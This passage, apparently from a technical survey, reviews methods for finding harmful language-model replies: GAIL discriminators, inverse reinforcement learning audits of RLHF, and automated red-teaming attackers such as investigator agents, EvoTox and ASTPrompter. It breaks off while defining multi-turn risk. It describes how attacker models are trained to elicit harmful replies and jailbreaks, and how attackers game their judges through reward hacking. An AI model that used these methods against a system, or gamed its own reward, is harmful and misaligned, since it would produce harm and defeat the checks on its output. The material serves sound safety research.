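Kasmanoff and Zalkikar (2025), in *Limitation Learning*, used GAIL to look for harmful replies. Their paper appeared in August 2025, but its newest reference dates from 2020 and its models are tiny by current standards. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar took the human replies from film scripts in the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus, using exchanges of one line and one reply, each at most five tokens long. They represented each of the 1,929 tokens in their vocabulary, which included punctuation marks, as a word embedding, a list of 300 numbers.

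They first trained the policy by behavioral cloning, with 30 passes over more than 8,000 exchanges. They then ran GAIL on 12,000 film lines and updated the discriminator five times for every update to the policy.

The highest-reward replies often combined words with a question mark, while some of the lowest-reward replies were only punctuation. The policy answered the line "turn around!" with three question marks, where the reply in the film was "what ?", and received a very low reward. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar concluded that the discriminator penalized replies without words, even when question marks alone conveyed much the same meaning.

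Kasmanoff and Zalkikar also gave the discriminator replies made of five random tokens. Most received a low reward, but a few received a high one despite being nonsense. They regard these few as crucial to understanding conversational models, because a deployed system might produce something similar. They conclude that their work is the first to show how GAIL can characterize the sensitivity of dialogue models to producing harmful replies.

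Kasmanoff and Zalkikar's description of the training contains a sign error. They say the discriminator minimizes the objective V, and they label human replies 0 and the policy's replies 1. But minimizing V would push the discriminator's output D toward 1 on human replies and toward 0 on the policy's, the reverse of those labels. The discriminator should maximize V, as in Ho and Ermon's original algorithm. The error is probably only in the text, since Kasmanoff and Zalkikar report that the discriminator learned to tell human replies from the policy's.

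### Does the experiment measure sensitivity to harm?

A more serious problem is that the experiment did not measure harm. Nobody labeled the replies as harmful or harmless, and no judge scored them. Threats and insults are common in film dialogue, so a policy can earn a high reward by copying them. The examples in the paper are mostly garbled or odd rather than harmful.

Measuring sensitivity also requires changing the input, but Kasmanoff and Zalkikar varied the replies instead, testing many of them, including random ones. They did not compare an input with an edited version of itself, so their results don't identify any feature of an input that makes a harmful reply more likely.

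A high reward for nonsense may reflect a flaw in the discriminator rather than in the dialogue model. With 1,929 tokens there are about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ five-token replies, and training covered only thousands of exchanges. Almost every random sequence is text that neither source produced, so training did not constrain D's reward for it. It would be surprising if D gave low rewards to all of these sequences.

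Even an accurate discriminator would give high rewards to replies that are more typical of people than of the model. At a reward of 3.04, the model produces the reply only a twentieth as often as people do. A harmful reply peculiar to the model has a large p_model and a small p_human, so its reward is close to zero. An analyst looking for the model's own failures should therefore start with the lowest rewards.

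Kasmanoff and Zalkikar give a reasonable answer to part of this criticism, arguing that the reward function offers insight into what the network might have produced if its training had gone differently. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward replies more probable, so further training could lead the network to produce nonsense that has a high reward. This is a real danger when developers train against a reward model that they no longer update.

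The danger is smaller in GAIL itself. The policy has to sample a reply before training can reinforce it, and a random sequence of tokens may never come up. If the policy started producing such nonsense, the next discriminator update would classify it as the policy's output and lower its reward. The random probe is therefore best seen as a test of the reward signal. It can point to possible risks in a model that someone might train later, but it doesn't estimate the risk from the current one.

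### Earlier tests of humans against machines

Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, trained a discriminator to distinguish human email replies from those of the model behind Gmail's Smart Reply feature. The discriminator was right 62.5 percent of the time. It picked up two known weaknesses of the model, which wrote replies of the wrong length and overused stock phrases such as "Thank you". But it relied too heavily on length and favored long replies even when they were incoherent.

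*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) used a discriminator's score as the reward for a dialogue model. On 200 items, human raters preferred the new model's single replies 62 percent of the time and an earlier system's 18 percent, so the score was useful for improving ordinary conversation.

Li and colleagues also tested the discriminators they used for evaluation, which *Limitation Learning* did not do. They built cases where they knew the right result in advance. A discriminator should be right half the time when it has to separate human dialogue from other human dialogue, and always right when it has to separate human dialogue from random utterances. Across four such tests, the average error was between 0.152 and 0.232, depending on the discriminator's design.

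A further check showed that success at fooling a discriminator can be misleading. Replies randomly sampled from a standard model passed as human 37 percent of the time, partly because they were incoherent. Every other method's replies passed less than 10 percent of the time. The sampled replies were also the hardest to tell apart from randomly chosen human lines.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, searched for nonsensical replies that the discriminator would score highly. They trained a generator to maximize the discriminator's score, added its replies to the discriminator's training data and repeated both steps. In an early round, the generator answered "Why does anything exist?" with a reply that began "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother", and the discriminator accepted it as human. After about 30 rounds, the discriminator's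 accuracy stayed above 75 percent on all the attacks collected so far.

The training also helped on unfamiliar models, though less. Accuracy on replies sampled from GPT-3 rose from 46.0 to 62.6 percent (guessing would give 50). These results support both readings of Kasmanoff and Zalkikar's probe. The strange replies revealed faults in the discriminator, many of which were fixed by retraining it on those replies. They also showed that a generator will drift into nonsense if the discriminator rewarding it has not been retrained.

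Researchers still use discriminators that distinguish human from model output. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains language models with both a discriminator's reward and automatic correctness checks. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyzes self-play, in which a model learns from comparisons with its own earlier output, as a form of adversarial imitation.

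### Repairing the method

To find harm with an imitation discriminator, an analyst would first replace the film dialogue with safe replies that people had written or approved for every input, including the dangerous ones. Harmful replies would then have almost no probability under the reference, and the best D would be close to 1 for any the model gave. The analyst would then collect the replies with the lowest rewards.

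The same collection would include many harmless replies, because D also approaches 1 when the model uses a format or phrase that the reference writers never use. *Right in the Right Way* addresses a related problem in training. Its discriminator receives only model answers that have passed a correctness check, so it can't separate the sources just by detecting wrong answers. An analyst could similarly match the model's replies and the safe ones on length, format and topic, which would leave fewer differences unrelated to harm. A separate judge would still have to decide which of the collected replies are harmful.

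The discriminator's training data should also include random and scrambled text, labeled as not human. This trains D to reject at least some kinds of nonsense, and attacks like those of Gao and colleagues can find others. Older examples need to stay in the data, because discriminators tend to misclassify them once training on them stops. *Right in the Right Way* mixes recent model outputs with stored ones for this reason.

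The last check is whether the target model can produce the text that the discriminator flags. An analyst with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the probability of that exact reply. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to at most 1, so the average five-token sequence in Kasmanoff and Zalkikar's vocabulary has a probability of no more than 1 in 2.7 × 10¹⁶. A service that produced a billion replies a day would need about 70,000 years to produce 2.7 × 10¹⁶ replies.

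The probability of one exact wording understates the danger when many wordings carry the same harm. Sending the input repeatedly and having the judge count harmful replies is more informative, because it estimates query risk directly. All the evidence of harm then comes from the sampling and the judge, and the discriminator only helps decide where to look. It could still be useful for this, because it may reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to write into the standard.

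### Inverse reinforcement learning as an audit

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar acknowledge that GAIL gives only a proxy for the true reward, and they recommend more advanced methods as a next step. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behavior. Researchers have used it to find out what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) taught models to favor. In RLHF, developers train a model to earn high scores from a reward model. The analyst compares the model's replies before and after this training, rather than comparing the model with people.

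Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a standard description of RLHF, in which training raises the reward but penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best trained model satisfies

p_after(y | x) = p_before(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

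R(x, y) = β log(p_after(y | x) / p_before(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The central quantity is a ratio of two probabilities, as in GAIL, but here the ratio shows which replies became more common during training.

The equation also shows why the reward is ambiguous. Adding 10 to the reward of every reply to one input multiplies the exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, so the model's behavior does not change. Many different reward functions therefore explain the same behavior equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. This is a serious limitation for sensitivity analysis because the inferred reward, like a reward model trained on preferences, has no common zero point for comparing different inputs.

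Several studies put replies on a common scale by scoring them without the input. This loses the context, so "Yes, go ahead" gets the same score whether the user asked about getting a haircut or taking an overdose.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, took this approach with two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters). They first fine-tuned the models with RLHF, using a known toxicity classifier as the reward so that they could compare the inferred reward with the real one. They then trained a simple scoring layer to score non-toxic text higher than toxic text, with a double penalty when it ranked a pair in the wrong order. The resulting rewards classified held-out comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger.

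These figures may be weaker evidence about the models' training than they seem. According to the paper's training details, the scoring layer was trained on 1,500 labeled comments from a public toxicity dataset. Such training can make the layer a good toxicity classifier regardless of what RLHF did to the model.

Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the original models on the inferred rewards. The smaller model's share of toxic continuations fell from 12.4 percent to 6.2 percent, about the same as the 6.7 percent from training on the real reward. The larger model is a weak test, because even the real reward only lowered its toxicity from 23.7 to 22.2 percent. When the initial RLHF had gone badly, the inferred reward for the smaller model was no better than guessing, and training on it raised toxicity to 16.5 percent.

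Non-identifiability was clear in the results. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward function after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of the saved versions classified text about equally well but scored it differently. Some heavily penalized toxic text, while others mainly gave high rewards to non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength because developers can choose the version that suits their needs. That helps when training a new model, but it is a weakness in an audit, which is supposed to establish what the existing model learned.

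High accuracy doesn't show that an inferred reward is the right one. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight to pairs that the inferred reward got wrong or scored almost equally. They measured how well the reward classified text, and they used STARC, a distance that ignores differences in scale and zero point, to measure how far its scores were from the true reward.

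| Method | F1 (higher is better) | STARC distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on errors found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on wrong or nearly tied pairs, no labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version that classified best was further from the true reward than the standard method was. Patel and colleagues write that this version has the lowest distance, but their results contradict this. An auditor who didn't know the true reward would see only the good classification score.

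### Measuring the ambiguity

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to measure how ambiguous the inferred reward is. They write the reward of a reply as θ · φ(y), where φ(y) is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text and θ is a list of weights. The analysis begins with a broad bell curve for each weight, centered on zero. It then updates the curves with pairs of replies to the same prompt, using

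P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(α θ · [φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)]),

where y⁺ comes from the model after training against toxicity, y⁻ comes from the model before it, α is a fixed constant and σ is the same function as in the reward-model loss. The result, called the posterior, is a probability distribution over possible weights. A wide posterior means that many different rewards still fit the data.

Bou and colleagues divided the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the starting point for the next. The final reward was higher for the trained model's reply in 75.2 percent of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3 percent for the larger Llama-3.1-8B. It ranked a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one 83 percent of the time for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger. On a separate test of helpfulness, it ranked the preferred reply higher in about 73 percent of pairs for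 both models.

The posterior narrowed with each round. Its log-determinant, which measures its overall volume, was −196 after a single-round analysis and −897 after five rounds. Because Llama-3.2-1B represents a text with 2,048 numbers, this means the variance of a typical weight fell by roughly 29 percent. Accuracy on pairs was slightly lower after five rounds, at 75.2 percent compared with 76.0 percent after the single-round analysis.

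Bou and colleagues say the sequential procedure reduced ambiguity, but exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrives in five batches or all at once. Either the single-round analysis used less data, or the difference comes from the approximation that makes the calculation feasible. A narrow posterior also doesn't show that the inferred reward is correct. If the true reward depends on something that φ(y) leaves out, more data will narrow the posterior around a wrong answer.

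The posterior also gives an uncertainty for each reply, which Bou and colleagues use to flag text where the inferred reward may be unreliable. This uncertainty correlated at 0.989 with how unusual the text was compared with the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the mathematics of a linear model, where both the variance of the reward and the squared distance used to measure unusualness are weighted sums of products of the entries in φ(y). The result confirms that the method detects unusual text, which is useful, but unusual text isn't necessarily harmful.

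In another test, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and tried to identify the affected replies. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect detection. The uncertainty of the inferred reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, its average 0.63 to 0.71, and an ordinary toxicity classifier 0.55 to 0.58. The toxicity classifier is a weak baseline here, because irrelevant keywords don't make a reply toxic. A detector built to find unusual text would have been a better one.

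In the most informative experiment, the researchers used the inferred rewards for training. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from the second round onward led to fluent replies and reduced toxicity about as much as the real reward. The first-round result is good evidence for Kasmanoff and Zalkikar's argument that a flawed reward can warn of what training will produce. It is far stronger evidence than a high score for random text because the failure was observed in a model trained on the reward.

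IRL has been more successful at recovering known rewards than at discovering unknown harms. Beigi and colleagues tested their method on 7-billion-parameter models with five known reward models, and the rank correlations between inferred and real scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. But they needed roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples of bad behavior to identify which parts of the reward encouraged it. They acknowledge that this limits the method for problems nobody has anticipated.

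Rare failures are harder still, because the analysis is limited to the replies in its data. Patel and colleagues used 20,000 pairs for each model family, with one reply from the trained model in each pair. A harmful reply that occurs once in 10,000 tries would appear about twice in such a dataset. If it occurs only after a kind of input that the dataset lacks, it would probably not appear at all.

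## Searching for inputs that lead to harmful replies

Sending a well-trained target model many ordinary messages and having the judge score the replies rarely uncovers failures. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages has a query risk of 1 in 100 and that the rest carry no risk. A randomly chosen message then has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, and an analyst would need about three million tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can pass a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

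A search policy uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. The policy is usually a language model that writes messages to the target model. The judge scores each reply, and training makes the policy more likely to write messages that lead to high-scoring replies. Researchers call this automated red teaming and often call the search policy the attacker.

### What the search rewards

Most methods reward some combination of harm, naturalness and variety. A general objective is

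J(π) = E[s(x, y)] + α E[log p_ref(x)] + β H(π),

where π is the search policy, x is an input it proposes, y is the target model's reply and s is the judge's score. The probability p_ref(x) comes from a reference language model and is higher for ordinary sentences than for strings of unrelated tokens. H(π) is the entropy of the policy, −E[log π(x)], which grows as the policy spreads its probability over more inputs. The analyst chooses the weights α and β.

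For a judge that answers only yes or no, the average of s over many replies to one input is that input's query risk, as the judge measures it. Writing S(x) for this average, the policy that maximizes J is

π*(x) ∝ p_ref(x)^(α/β) · exp(S(x)/β).

If two equally natural inputs have average scores of 0.9 and 0.8, then under this formula the best policy proposes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.01. Without a variety term, the policy proposes a single successful input over and over.

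Without the naturalness term, inputs tend to become gibberish. Random strings of tokens far outnumber meaningful sentences, so rewarding a policy only for harm and variety pushes it toward them. The failures it finds may be real, but ordinary users would not type the inputs that cause them.

Neither term corrects the judge's errors. If the judge gives 0.99 to some harmless replies and 0.9 to harmful ones, the policy will favor inputs that produce the harmless replies, which is called reward hacking. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports more reward hacking and simpler attacks when training used a single goal and one automatic detector for the reward. Training on many goals with varied language-model judges produced no significant examples of reward hacking.

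When α equals β, the last two terms of J combine into −β KL(π ‖ p_ref), the KL penalty that RLHF uses to keep a model close to its starting point. Many search methods use this penalty because it is simple, but with it the analyst can't put more weight on variety without also putting more on naturalness.

### Trigger inputs and early search policies

In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2019) asked whether dialogue models could produce insults and threats even if their training data was friendly. They trained small models on technical-support chats (Ubuntu), recorded telephone conversations (Switchboard) and film subtitles (OpenSubtitles). For each of 1,000 hostile sentences, they searched for a trigger input, one that leads the model to give that sentence a high probability. The search changed one word of the input at a time and kept the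 changes that raised that probability.

For sampled replies, a hit meant that the hostile sentence's average log-probability per word was at least as high as that of real replies in the test data. To count as natural, an input had to pass a similar test under a separate language model. The table shows the share of hostile sentences with a hit for the more flexible of two model designs.

| Training data | Greedy decoding, any input | Sampling, any input | Sampling, natural input |
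|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| Switchboard | 0% | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| OpenSubtitles | 6.6% | 73.5% | 60.8% |

Requiring natural inputs removed surprisingly few hits. But a hit can still be a very unlikely reply. The threshold for the Ubuntu model was an average log-probability of −3.93 per word, counting the marker that ends the reply as a word, so a four-word threat could qualify with a probability of about 1 in 340 million. Under a stricter test, in which every word had to reach the threshold, the hit rates for natural inputs fell to 10.2 percent for Ubuntu, zero for Switchboard and 9.8 percent for OpenSubtitles.

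He and Glass also ran the search on replies that the Ubuntu model was known to give under greedy decoding. The search found a trigger for 82.8 percent of them, so the zeros in the greedy column are good evidence that triggers are rare, but they don't prove that none exist.

A list of target sentences limits the search to harms that someone has already written down. *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models* (Yu and Sagae, 2021) uses a classifier's score instead. Yu and Sagae trained a prober to write the user's next message in conversations with BlenderBot, an open-source chatbot. The reward was the classifier's score for BlenderBot's reply, minus a KL penalty. One version also subtracted the classifier's score for the message itself, so that the prober could not earn a high reward just by writing offensive messages.

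People rated about 150 exchanges for each method. When BlenderBot wrote the user's messages without training to cause harm, 9.2 percent of its replies were unsafe. The prober raised this to 22.4 percent, and the version with the extra penalty to 26.3 percent. With the penalty, 17.1 percent of the user's messages were themselves unsafe, about the same as before training.

Yu and Sagae argue that their method exposes deeper problems than human attackers do. They cite earlier work in which only 12.9 percent of safe human messages led to offensive replies. Their own totals are not enough to test this claim, because they combine the results for safe and unsafe messages. If every unsafe message received an unsafe reply, only 11 percent of the safe messages did, but the true figure could be higher.

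The reward was still rising when Yu and Sagae stopped training. With more training, the prober began many messages with the same few words, and its messages became less coherent.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a 280-billion-parameter chatbot from DeepMind. They first had an ordinary language model write half a million questions, and 3.7 percent of the chatbot's replies were offensive, a high enough rate for random generation to work. Training the question-writing model by reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty raised the rate above 40 percent, but 78 percent of the questions then contained the word "invisible". With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied as those of paid human attackers and about as likely to cause offensive replies.

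### Investigator agents

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an investigator, a model that reads a description of an unwanted reply and writes a prompt meant to produce it. Searching separately for every unwanted reply is slow, whereas with an investigator most of the computation happens once, during training.

If the unwanted reply is an exact text y, the objective is

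L = E[log p(y | x)] + β₁ H(π) − β₂ H(π, p),

where p is the target model's probability and H(π, p) = −E[log p(x)] is low when the target model finds the prompt ordinary. This is the general objective with the log-probability of the reply in place of the judge's score. β₁ is the weight on variety and β₂ the weight on naturalness. With both weights at 1, the best investigator draws prompts from p(x | y) ∝ p(x) p(y | x). By Bayes' rule, these are the prompts that would have come before y if the target model had written both.

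Li and colleagues first sent existing prompts to the target model and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from the reply. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, to favor prompts that made the desired text more probable. DPO forces β₁ and β₂ to be equal, and some investigators collapsed onto prompts that asked the target model to repeat the text, which show little about the model.

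To restore variety, they ran DPO several more times with the reward

log p(y | x) − λ log π_prev(x | y), where λ = β₁ − β₂.

Here π_prev is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. Prompts that those investigators would probably have written earn less reward, so each new round has to find different ones. This is a form of Frank–Wolfe optimization, a standard algorithm that builds a solution by averaging successive steps. The final investigator combines the investigators from all the rounds.

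The table gives results on 4,096 passages of ordinary web text. The prompt scores are based on log-probabilities, so values closer to zero are better.

| Investigator | Average prompt | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After one round of DPO | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

On average, the combined investigator's prompts were worse than plain DPO's, but its best prompt was better. One would expect this if different passages need different strategies.

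Li and colleagues then tried to elicit harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B, using up to 25 prompts for each goal. They succeeded on all 50 harmful requests in a subset of the AdvBench benchmark. Their reward for this task was originally the probability that the reply opened by agreeing to help. Because a reply can open that way and still be harmless, they added a judge that checked the rest. They acknowledge that their final grader still produces some false positives.

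The same prompts worked on 26 percent of the requests when sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The investigator's initial training data consisted of real chat logs, which may have included attacks written by people. When Li and colleagues replaced the logs with synthetic conversations, the success rate fell to zero on Claude but stayed at 100 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. The commercial models in this test are now old, but the comparison suggests that the successes on Claude depended on attacks people had already invented.

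The investigator can also pursue goals such as "the reply supports this common misconception", using a judge instead of an exact text to determine success. The combined investigator reached 85.2 percent of 3,600 such goals, where a goal counted as reached if any of 25 prompts worked. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7 percent per prompt would be enough to produce this result. The investigator reached 81.7 percent before any DPO, so most of the success came from its initial training and the repeated attempts.

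### When harmful replies are too rare to reward

A search policy can't learn from a judge that always returns zero. If an input has a query risk of one in a million, the policy will almost certainly sample only safe replies to it. The same is true if a rewording raises the risk to one in a thousand and the policy samples only a few replies. Schwettmann (2025), in a talk titled *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes this as the main obstacle to finding very rare behaviors with reinforcement learning.

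In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), Chowdhury and colleagues at the non-profit research lab Transluce trained agents to write realistic prompts that elicit specified behaviors from open-weight models in the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, according to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. The agents' reward is the propensity bound, a lower limit on how often and how strongly the replies show the behavior. A separate proposal model supplies replies that the target model would rarely give.

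Standard probability theory gives a bound of this kind. If q is the proposal model and s is a positive score, then

log E_p[s(x, y)] ≥ E_q[log s(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)].

The left side averages over the target model's replies, and the right side averages over the proposal model's. If the proposal model always writes the same harmful reply, and that reply has a score of 1, the bound is the log-probability that the target model gives to that reply. When a rewording raises this probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the bound rises from −13.8 to −6.9, so the policy gets a reward for progress long before ordinary sampling produces a harmful reply.

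### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search needs no training. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) presents EvoTox, which starts from a question in an existing dataset of harmful questions. A language model rephrases the question in five ways, each aimed at a category such as racist or insulting content. The target model answers all five, and Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, scores the answers. The version whose answer scores highest becomes the starting point for the next round, unless the current question's answer scored higher. Ten rounds test 50 rephrasings.

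The researchers tested four models with between 7 and 671 billion parameters and repeated every search 100 times. They compared EvoTox with random search, which drew questions from the same dataset, and with two fixed prompt sets, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. They also compared it with two kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Every method had the same number of tests and was judged by the highest toxicity score it reached. In each comparison, a randomly chosen EvoTox run scored higher than a randomly chosen run of the other method more than 90 percent of the time. Writing new questions increased the running time by 22 to 35 percent on average, depending on the model.

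Much of this advantage may come from the choice of comparison. The fixed prompts are mostly requests for dangerous help, while Perspective measures rude and hateful language, so a calm set of instructions for a crime can score close to zero. One jailbreak method had the lowest refusal rate, yet its replies scored far lower than EvoTox's. EvoTox also prompts its rephrasing model to aim for hateful content, which random search never does. A fairer baseline would generate 50 rephrasings with the same instructions but without selecting among them. Corbo and colleagues did not run this baseline, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from evolution.

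Their human evaluation does show that replies to the evolved questions were toxic. Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists rated replies from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Replies to the original questions averaged 1.6, and replies to the evolved ones averaged 4.5. A separate group of 81 people found the evolved questions slightly less fluent than the originals but more fluent than the jailbreaks.

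Corbo and colleagues tried to increase variety by halving any toxicity score above 0.35, which makes the search less likely to settle on its current best question. This version often reached higher maximum scores than the basic version, but its typical results were no better.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing comes from work on aircraft and self-driving cars. A simulated car will crash if enough strange things happen at once, so a search that rewards only crashes may find absurd ones. Adaptive stress testing therefore gives a higher reward to crashes caused by more probable events.

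Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, apply the idea to language models. Their attacker continues a harmless Reddit conversation, and the target model continues from there. The reward is

R = a·u(reply) + b·u(prompt and reply) + c·log p(prompt | conversation)/length,

where u is a score from the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and p is the target model's own probability. The weights a, b and c set the balance. The middle term covers text that is harmful only in combination, such as a harmless "yes" to a harmful question.

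The next table compares ASTPrompter with other sources of prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. Log perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, so lower values mean more natural prompts.

| Source of prompts | Unsafe replies | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Model fine-tuned on prompts that lead to toxic text | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier attack method | 5.7% | 4.42 |
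| Attacks written by people | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Untrained model | 2.6% | 3.07 |

ASTPrompter found far more failures than the other methods while staying fairly natural. Hardy and colleagues stress that its log perplexity is within 0.6 of the untrained model's. However, a difference of 0.6 per token adds up to 12 over a 20-token prompt, which makes the whole prompt roughly 160,000 times less probable than a typical one from the untrained model. ASTPrompter's prompts are therefore "likely" only in comparison with those of other attacks.

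"Likely" also means likely according to the target model, which may write quite differently from its users. The targets were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, so the failure rates don't carry over to commercial chatbots. Llama Guard 3 supplied both the reward and the final scores, and each result in the table comes from a single run.

Raising c makes the prompts more natural but less effective. Hardy and colleagues varied c to trace a curve of the best available trade-offs. An analyst could use such a curve to estimate how unusual an input has to be before failures become common, which is more informative than a single success rate.

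Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, look for realistic failures by searching for categories of user queries, described in plain language, that lead a model to violate a written specification of its character. A category is useful if it is broad enough to occur in real use but specific enough to cause the violation reliably. Such a category also reveals more about the cause of the failure than one odd sentence does.

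### Keeping the search broad

Even with current models, a search policy tends to produce less varied attacks as it improves. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker with 14 billion parameters against a smaller target model that was also learning to refuse. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, with a very weak KL penalty. Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks written for the same request. The table shows three runs after 12 rounds of training.

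| Run | First-attempt success before training | After training | Variety retained | Retained, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 85% | 63% | 71% |
| 2 | 0% | 58% | 61% | 68% |
| 3 | 0% | 77% | 63% | 72% |

Variety fell partly because attacks became longer during training, and longer attacks tended to be more similar on this measure even before training. After an approximate adjustment for length, the loss was still about 30 percent. In two of the runs variety rose at first, so checking only the early rounds would have missed the decline.

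In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, adding a reward for variety sometimes produced attacks that were both more varied and more effective on unfamiliar tasks. It also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. Pooling results from several searches with different settings may be safer than relying on one.

*GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's account of its automated red-teamer, lists diversity as a goal alongside generalization and validity. Generalization means one attacker should work on new models and new kinds of task without retraining. Validity means the automated attacker may control only what a real attacker could. For example, if a search finds a failure by rewriting the system prompt, an ordinary user may not be able to cause the same failure.

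### Reading the results

A confirmed failure proves that a bad input exists, but a search's success rate is not the rate of harmful replies in ordinary use. If D is the input distribution in ordinary use, the two rates are

search success rate = Σ π(x) r(x) and rate in use = Σ D(x) r(x).

Both sums contain the same query risks r(x), but training changes π to favor inputs where r(x) is high, so Perez and colleagues could get two very different rates of harmful replies from the same unchanged chatbot. Neither is the chatbot's rate with real users.

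Estimating the probability of a harmful reply from search results requires an explicit input distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to construct this distribution before searching. Their estimates apply to prompts from that distribution, which may differ from the messages people send.

Comparing models by attack success rates is also risky, because the ranking can depend on the strength of the search. A model that looks safe under a weak search may give harmful replies under a stronger one. In *BLOOM-WILT*, the attacking model revises its strategy after each scored round, and a second component looks for revealing replies. This method beat its baseline in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behavior and overturned the baseline's ranking of the models by safety.

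Before reporting a set of failures, an analyst should draw fresh replies to every input the search selected. Suppose a policy tries 10,000 inputs once each and all have a query risk of 1 in 1,000. About ten will receive a harmful reply, and in the search records they will look the same as inputs that always fail. If the analyst draws a thousand new replies to each of the ten, about one per input will be harmful, whereas all thousand would be harmful for an input that always fails. The analyst must exclude the original harmful reply from the new count, because it is the reason the input was selected.

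The new replies also need a judge that played no part in the search. In the BlenderBot experiment, the classifier rated the prober without the extra penalty as slightly more successful, but people found more unsafe replies from the version with the penalty. The samples were so small that chance could explain this disagreement, but the classifier's scores alone would not have revealed it.

Each input should have a likelihood score from a language model trained on real user messages. Corbo and colleagues used a simple model trained on English novels, which can detect gibberish but is a poor measure of how likely people are to write something to a chatbot. The score is most useful when compared with the scores of a sample of real messages of similar length. If an input is less probable than any of them, the harmful reply is still a failure, but it probably matters more for deliberate attacks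 than for ordinary use.

A count of distinct failures shows whether the search found many problems or one problem many times. Perez and colleagues sorted the failing questions into 100 groups by wording. Tava points out that automatic grouping can miss repetition, because two paraphrases of one template may look different enough to count separately. People should therefore read examples from each group. Methods that fill a grid of topics and styles make variety part of the search itself.

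If a search finds nothing, the analyst should test it on known failures, as He and Glass did. One way is to train a copy of the target model to misbehave on certain inputs and see how many of them the search finds. If it misses most of these planted failures, then finding nothing in the original model is only weak evidence that the model has no failures. Even a search that finds them all may miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

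## Harmful replies that emerge over several turns

A conversation is more than a list of prompts because each reply becomes part of the next input. If a model agrees on the third turn that a user's neighbors are spying on them, it reads its own agreement again before every later reply. A chance mistake early on can therefore make further mistakes more likely. (A turn here means one user message and the reply to it.)

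The number of possible inputs also grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If there are 10^500 possible messages of 100 tokens, there are 10^2,500 possible sequences of five, not counting the model's replies. The analyst can't write realistic user messages in advance either, because what a person types on turn 5 depends on the reply they got on turn 4.

### Trajectory risk and time to failure

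A trajectory is a whole conversation, with every message and reply in order. Query risk still applies to each reply in it, with the full history as the input. To describe the trajectory as a whole, the analyst records T, the first turn with a harmful reply. The trajectory risk over n turns is P(T ≤ n). The hazard on turn t is the probability that the reply on that turn is harmful when all the earlier ones were safe:

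λ_t = P(T = t | T ≥ t), and so P(T ≤ n) = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_n).

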